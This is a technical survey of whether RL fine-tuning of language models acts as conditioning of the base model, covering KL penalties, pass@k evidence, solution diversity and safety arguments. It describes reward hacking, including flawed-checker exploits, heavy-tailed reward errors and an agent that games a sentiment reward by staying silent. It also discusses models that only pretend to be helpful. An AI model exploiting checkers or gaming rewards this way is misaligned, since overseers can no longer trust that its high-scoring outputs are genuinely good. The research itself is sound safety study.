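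Without a penalty, AIME accuracy fell even though the training reward kept rising. Penalties with β from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the fall. At β = 1, accuracy stopped improving but did not fall. Raising β sharply lowered the penalized divergence, KL(q‖π_ref), measured after 100 steps, but lowered the forward divergence, KL(π_ref‖q), much less. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trained model was dropping solutions that the reference model still used.

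A large forward divergence is weak evidence for this, because a model that merely stops making mistakes also has one. In the five-output example, the tilted distribution at β = 0.2 has a divergence of 0.65 nats in the usual direction and 1.81 in the forward direction. The way the two divergences change with β is more informative. Raising β to 1 reduces them to 0.11 and 0.12, so the forward divergence falls by the larger factor. The runs showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that they weren't following tilted distributions of the reference model. Adding to every group one correct answer sampled from the reference model did keep accuracy from falling. Such an answer is a sample from that model conditioned on success.

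Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, trained models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 8,523 competition problems. Runs without a KL penalty broke down after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps. Raising β from 0.001 to 0.04 in GRPO delayed the breakdown but substantially reduced accuracy. Lu and colleagues got better results by varying the instructions that accompanied each problem, with no KL penalty.

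These breakdowns are also called "collapse", but here the word means that accuracy dropped and entropy often spiked. The models became erratic instead of settling on a few correct answers. Neither p* nor a policy that always gives the same correct answer would fail in this way. Lambert describes a similar problem in *Tmax*, where training became more unstable when tasks took more than 10 turns and was stable below five. The Tmax team attributed the instability to differences between the model that generates the text and the model being trained, not to distance from the base model. A penalty can help with such failures without acting as a prior.

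### What pass@k can test

Much of the evidence on trained models comes from pass@k. On a prompt with success rate μ,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − μ)^k

Pass@k on a prompt depends only on the model's success rate there, so a model that always gives the same correct answer scores perfectly at every k. Pass@k therefore can't detect a loss of variety among correct answers to a prompt. When average pass@k falls at large k, the model must be solving some prompts less often than before. If training lowers the success rate on a prompt from one in 100 to one in 10,000, pass@256 on that prompt falls from 92 to 2.5 percent, while average accuracy hardly changes.

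Exact conditioning never lowers pass@k on any prompt, because the tilted distribution's success rate is at least as high as the base model's. If a trained model has a lower pass@k than its base model on the prompts it trained on, that is evidence that training did not act as conditioning. On new prompts, a lower pass@k may instead mean that what the model learned generalized badly.

A model that fails to find a solution in testing may also still be able to produce one. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) points out that many correct answers are too rare to appear in a finite sample. After 128 failures in a row, a success rate of 2.3 percent is still compatible with the data at the 95 percent confidence level.

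### Do base models overtake trained ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem but worse when both had many attempts. The base models already produced correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which suggested that training mostly made existing solutions more likely.

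In the most detailed reply, *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) examined whether such crossings are statistically reliable. Estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. Yang tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. The curves for all four appeared to cross, but only one crossing passed Yang's test, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for multiple comparisons.

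The token limit affects the result because an answer that runs out of space counts as wrong, and base models often write longer answers. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the base model of DeepScaleR-1.5B ran out of space on 31 percent of its answers and the trained model on 12 percent. On the same 1,000 prompts, there was no crossing at 8,000 tokens, an unreliable one at 16,000 and a reliable one at 32,000.

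Half of those prompts came from DeepScaleR's own training data, so this result comes close to the test that matters for conditioning. However, neither half was significant when analysed separately. Yang then compared four models with their base models on 1,060 new competition problems, with 128 answers per problem and a limit of 32,000 tokens:

| Trained model | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@128 | Reliable crossing? |
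|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

Crossings therefore occur in some models but not others. Confirming differences of this size requires testing on many problems. The same applies to the Qwen3-14B run in *What Broke & Why* (2026), where pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 66.7 to 63.3 percent.

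Yang also trained several models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and tested them on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. All four GRPO runs, including one with a weak KL penalty, fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

### Where the losses come from

Under a tilted distribution, two prompts with the same base success rate must end with the same success rate. Yang found two AIME problems that the base model of ProRL-1.5B each solved in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one 105 times and the other never. The odds of success rose 37-fold on the first problem, and the same update would have brought the second to 82 percent too. GRPO's normalization can give prompts different effective values of β, so one problem might improve more than the other, but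 no positive β would make either worse.

Success rates rose on most of the hardest problems that the base model could solve, often severalfold, but fell to zero on 2 to 3 percent of the problems it had solved. Those problems accounted for the entire loss at large k. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) had proposed a similar explanation, in which training pushes success rates toward one on some problems and toward zero on others.

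On the problems that dropped to zero, the trained models nearly always finished their answers and kept repeating one wrong result, often the base model's most common mistake. Even when Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, the models failed to complete most of these solutions. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) likewise reports that training reinforces answers the base model already favours, correct or not. An exact gradient step on such a prompt would instead reduce the most common mistake fastest. Yang's competition problems were not in the training data, so habits carried over from other problems are the likelier cause of the repeated mistakes.

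Some studies report gains that persist at large k. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that when models could use tools to look up information, the trained model's lead over its base model grew with the number of attempts, k. The paper attributes this to a shift toward existing strategies that succeed more often. Conditioning would cause the same shift, and it could make the lead grow over a limited range of k if the base model solved some tasks only very rarely.

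*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave the model some help from a teacher on problems where every attempt had failed and the reward therefore provided no signal. This improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary training did. The teacher supplies solutions that the base model might almost never find, so the result doesn't show whether reinforcement learning alone conditions the base model.

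### Comparing correct answers directly

Conditioning can only use solutions that the base model already produces, and several comparisons are consistent with this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, choosing the most likely token at each step, got wrong before training and right afterwards. With 64 sampled attempts, the base model solved all 29. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) looked for the decisive steps of trained models' solutions in the base models' answers. On problems that the base model solved in five to seven of eight attempts, all 26 steps examined also appeared in its correct answers. These results show that the base model could already produce the solutions, but not that training preserved their relative proportions.

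d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured the proportions more directly. Their benchmark, ModeBench, contains problems with several solutions, such as colouring a graph or reaching a target number by arithmetic. Its checker decides whether an answer is correct and also which solution it uses, so differences in wording don't count. If q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c, their measure of variety is

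1 − Σ q_c²

This is the probability that two correct answers use different solutions. Exact conditioning would leave it unchanged on each prompt, even as accuracy rose.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained with three algorithms in five domains and tested on problems it had not seen. The variety of its solutions fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In the Python domain, it solved 73 of 128 problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 afterwards. Smaller models had the same pattern.

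This is stronger evidence against conditioning than a fall in pass@k, because the measure includes only correct answers. But the test problems were new, so poor generalization may have contributed to the result. The measure also includes only problems with a minimum number of correct answers, and these problems may differ before and after training. Such a difference can't explain the fall in Python, because a model that is right at least as often has at least as many chances to produce a second solution.

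d'Aliberti and colleagues also found little variety in deployed models. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured 128 graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts, but eight attempts at the same graph produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. Without its base model for comparison, we can't tell how much of this narrowness came from reinforcement learning.

A separate experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with different strengths β of a KL penalty toward the initial model. A larger β preserved more variety but lowered pass@8. The exact optimum has the same shares at every positive β, so the penalty must have preserved variety by some means other than changing the optimal shares, perhaps by slowing the drift during training.

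## Whether conditioning is what one should want

Even if training could reach p* exactly, a developer might not want it to. When Korbak presented the Bayesian account to other alignment researchers online in 2022, several disputed his claim that a language model shouldn't write only the single best text.

### One best answer or many

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied that developers often should aim for a policy with zero entropy, which always gives the same output to a given prompt. He argued that a model should choose the output that looks best given its beliefs, and that the best action isn't random. He saw staying close to the original distribution as something of a hack, and preferred to describe more accurately what one cares about and then optimize that.

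Christiano acknowledged that randomness can help when a model makes several attempts and has no memory of the earlier ones. Suppose exactly one of two approaches to a problem works, and the model gives them chances of 60 and 40 percent. If it always chooses the first, it succeeds 60 percent of the time, and a second attempt doesn't help. Choosing the first with probability 0.6 on each of two attempts raises this to 76 percent. But a model that remembers its first attempt can try the other approach next, so it always succeeds within two attempts without randomness. Christiano therefore wanted variety to be part of the reward, for example by rewarding a solution when all previous attempts had failed.

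He saw practical uses for the KL penalty that don't require the final policy to be a posterior. The penalty keeps the model exploring, and it makes the policy change slowly enough for the reward model to stay accurate and perhaps for human overseers to keep up.

Evan Hubinger, who later led the paper *Conditioning Predictive Models*, thought it very important that training should produce some conditional of the original model. Christiano's approach relies on people eventually giving good feedback on hard questions, such as whether a model is telling the truth. If they never can, strong optimization will favour answers that only look true, and staying close to existing data offers some protection. Staying close to the data is also a principled aim for someone who wants accurate predictions of the world, because the data are what the model is supposed to predict.

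Korbak suggested that web text might already reflect much of human knowledge and many human values, so feedback would need to make only a modest correction. The reward model would then have to be accurate only on texts that resemble web text. In his view, the disagreement depended on whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. A decision-maker should arguably take the best action in each situation, and staying close to the original model is at most a means to that end. In a conversational system that serves as a store of knowledge and common sense, staying close might be valuable in itself.

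Whether a developer should want conditioning depends largely on how far they trust the checker. A developer who has a perfect checker and needs one correct answer loses nothing if the model always gives the same one. If the checker misses something, closeness to the base model starts to matter even to a developer who needs only one answer.

### The safety case for conditioning

*Conditioning Predictive Models* turns Hubinger's side of the exchange into a proposal for using advanced models safely. It treats a language model as a predictor of what a data-collection process, such as a scrape of the internet, would record. A developer conditions the model on an observation, and the model infers which states of the world could have produced it and predicts what else would appear in the data. For example, the model could be given the start of a research project and predict the results a year later.

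If the model is predicting careful human researchers, its output should be about as safe as their work. The paper also argues that prediction is a simple objective, and therefore easier to train into a model reliably than other goals. It concludes that conditioning is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from such models. This case depends on fine-tuning yielding a conditional of the base model. If reward maximization instead produced an agent with aims of its own, we could no longer infer its behaviour from the behaviour of the people it had learned to predict.

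Even exact conditioning leaves open what the model has inferred from the condition. *Interactions with other approaches*, a separately published part of the same work by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, gives the example of training for helpfulness. The trained model could be predicting a very helpful AI or an AI pretending to be helpful, since both would earn the reward. The condition is clear when the reward is for a cat in the camera frame, but a reward for scenes that people find beautiful might select beautiful scenes or scenes arranged by someone who wants the rater's approval.

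The paper emphasizes the risk that a model might predict the output of another AI system, possibly a malign one. Conditioning on success can make this more likely. Suppose that, under the base model, AI systems write 1 percent of the answers to a certain problem and solve it half the time, while people solve it once in a thousand attempts. Conditioning on a correct answer then raises the probability of an AI author from 1 to 83 percent.

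### What exact conditioning guarantees

A tilted distribution with success rate μ makes no set of outputs S more than μ/A times as likely as under the base model. The success rate of p* is 1, so its limit is 1/A:

p*(S) ≤ π₀(S)/A

It also applies to the average of any harm h(y) that is never negative:

E_{p*}[h] ≤ E_{π₀}[h]/A

If A is 0.1, the expected harm can rise at most tenfold. This limit holds even if the developer doesn't know which outputs are harmful and doesn't mention them in the reward.

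No other policy that always passes the checker satisfies this limit. A policy that always passes but differs from p* must give some accepted output a probability above π₀(y)/A, because otherwise its probabilities would add up to less than 1.

A limit on the KL divergence gives much weaker protection. With A = 0.1, p* is 2.3 nats from the base model, and an output with a base probability of one in a million can rise to at most one in 100,000 under p*. Another policy at the same distance could produce that output 20 percent of the time.

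Jessica Taylor proposed "quantilizers," which use the same kind of limit. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes her motivation. A utility function may leave out things that people care about, so a system told only to make money on the stock market might cause a crash. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by utility and samples from the top fraction of a trusted distribution. If the fraction is 10 percent, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under that distribution. For a binary reward, p* is a quantilizer whose fraction equals A. But the designer of a quantilizer can choose the same fraction for every situation, whereas conditioning on success permits larger increases in probability on harder prompts.

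### A checker with a flaw

Suppose the base model answers a prompt correctly with probability 0.1 and produces an exploit, a wrong output that the checker accepts by mistake, with probability 0.000001. Every other output scores 0. The table shows how often the target distribution p_β produces the exploit when the exploit scores the same as a correct answer and when it scores slightly more.

| β | Exploit scores 1 | Exploit scores 1.1 |
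|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.001% | 0.007% |
| 0.02 | 0.001% | 0.15% |
| 0.01 | 0.001% | 18% |
| 0.005 | 0.001% | 99.98% |

With equal scores, the exploit's share stays at about 1 in 100,000 however small β becomes. Collapse onto a single output wouldn't necessarily make the exploit more likely, because ordinary gradient steps favour common outputs over rare ones with the same score, and purely random drift would end on the exploit in only about one run in 100,000.

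With a score of 1.1, the exploit becomes more likely than the correct answers once β falls below about 0.0087. The 1/A limit still holds, but A is now the exploit's base probability, one in a million, because the exploit has the top score. The limit therefore allows the exploit to become a million times as likely, which would make it certain.

A developer can prevent this by counting every score above 1 as 1. Hubinger and colleagues recommend bounded rewards because they limit the size of the update, but when β is small, the update can still favour one output over another by an enormous factor. They prefer to ask people how likely an output is to have the desired property and to use the logarithm of that probability as the reward. When β is 1, the update then favours an exploit rated 99 percent likely to be correct over a correct answer rated at 90 percent by a factor of only 1.1.

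The same gap can arise with a binary reward if the model can't represent p* and training can change only how often it uses each method. Suppose its honest method passes 90 percent of the time and its exploit always passes, so their average scores differ by 0.1. If the model starts with a probability of 0.1 of using the honest method and 0.000001 of using the exploit, the optimal policy at each β uses the exploit as often as the last column of the table shows.

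*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a further problem, caused by very large errors in the reward. If large errors are rare enough (a light tail), the optimal policies become more and more useful as the penalty weakens. But if they are more common (a heavy tail), some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model.

A short calculation shows why the penalty fails to stop such policies. Suppose the base model has a total probability of 10⁻¹² of producing outputs that mistakenly receive a reward of a million. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses, and otherwise copies the base model, raises the average reward by about 1,000, but its KL divergence from the base model is only 0.02 nats. A binary checker can't make errors this large. Kwa and colleagues also found that the reward models they measured were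 consistent with light tails, though they warn that future sources of reward might not be.

### Where the guarantee is weak

On hard prompts, A is tiny, so the limit of 1/A is too high to rule out much. If the base model finds a correct answer once in a million attempts and an exploit once in 10,000, exact conditioning produces the exploit 99 percent of the time.

p* also inherits any fault that the checker doesn't test for. If 5 percent of the base model's programs that pass the tests have a security flaw, so will 5 percent of the programs from p*.

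The limit applies to one response at a time. If a task has ten responses, the developer conditions each one separately, and A is always 0.1, a harmful combination could become up to 10 billion times as likely. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* makes the related point that a small change in the distribution of actions isn't quite what we want, because we care about the change in outcomes.

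The inequality also holds only for prompts on which training has reached p*. On any other prompt, the model's behaviour depends on how its training generalizes. Even on the training prompts, a developer can't assume the guarantee holds, because ordinary gradient steps don't preserve the base model's odds.

### When the base model is only an imitation

All these guarantees are relative to the base model, but developers usually trust the behaviour of the people it learned to imitate. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a limit on the KL divergence can fail because the base model differs from those people.

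Pretraining reduces KL(people‖model), so a well-trained model gives reasonable probability to the things people do, but it may also do things people never do. If a model matches people except that it takes an action they never take once in a thousand times, KL(people‖model) is only about 0.001 nats. A policy identical to that model incurs no KL penalty, even though KL(policy‖people) is infinite.

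Hubinger and colleagues make a similar observation and think collapse might even be desirable for that reason. A pretrained model spreads its probability widely enough to write things no person would, and a narrower model might do so less often.

The problem is most serious in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrators' behaviour and gives more prior weight to those with shorter programs. One such hypothesis is that the demonstrators will behave as usual until some unprecedented event and then switch to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. Data from before the event cannot distinguish this hypothesis from the one that they will always behave as usual, because both make the same predictions until then.

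If the imitator gives the hypothesis a weight of w, it gives every sequence of actions at least w times the probability that the new policy gives it. The policy's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at most −log w. For a weight of one in 22,000, this bound is about 10 nats.

The paper's theorem bounds the divergence by the lengths of the programs needed to describe the reward, the event and a number related to the target reward, plus a constant. The bound doesn't depend on how safely the demonstrators behaved. More training data helps only by raising the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened, and the paper proves that this complexity grows extremely slowly.

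This is a problem for conditioning too, because the new policy is itself a conditional of the imitator, namely what the imitator would predict if it became certain of the hypothesis. If such hypotheses account for most of the imitator's chance of passing a difficult check, p* will mostly follow them.

### The silent teacher

To test parts of this argument on a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and served as the agent's base model. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive in sentiment. The researchers struggled to find a suitable constant penalty, so they gave the agent a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

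With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. The first few silences used a large part of the KL budget, because Mixtral assigns a higher probability to empty turns once a conversation already contains several. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward the same behaviour, but the budget was too small for it to get all the way there.

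Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer a student with silence. They infer that the agent diverged by more than 10 nats from the conversations Mixtral had learned from, even when it diverged from Mixtral itself by 10 nats or less. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it judged the untrained model better than the 20-nat agent in 89 percent of pairs and better than the 10-nat agent in 85 percent.

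Spreading the same budget over a longer conversation didn't reduce the problem. Empty turns were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the divergence per token was lower. The paper recommends that developers watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

The evidence for the larger argument is still limited. The failure seen in the experiment, silence, is mild, and the theorem concerns an imitator that nobody can build. As the paper acknowledges, the experiment also doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are usually simple. It does show that an agent can, with only a small KL divergence, steer a base model into a simple pattern that the model would rarely start by itself.

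### Asking for help, and the objections

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the demonstrators assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true description of the demonstrators is among these hypotheses, the imitator never overestimates how likely they are to take an action. Any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is then within the same limit of the demonstrators. They leave open how to approximate such an imitator in practice.

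In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't do themselves. That would require a more direct definition of good and bad outcomes. The paper says that staying close to human behaviour could limit superhuman performance, which concedes part of the objection.

Another reader doubted that rewards are a better guide than imitation in new situations, because someone who can extend past rewards to a new situation can probably extend past behaviour to it as well. A third participant thought that rewards extend further, because curing malaria deserves a high reward even if the person giving the reward would never have taken some of the steps.

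The malaria example works because people can tell afterwards whether the disease is gone. Hubinger was concerned with goals such as truthfulness, where people may never be able to check the result. For those goals, an unfamiliar method that gets a high reward could just as well be an exploit.
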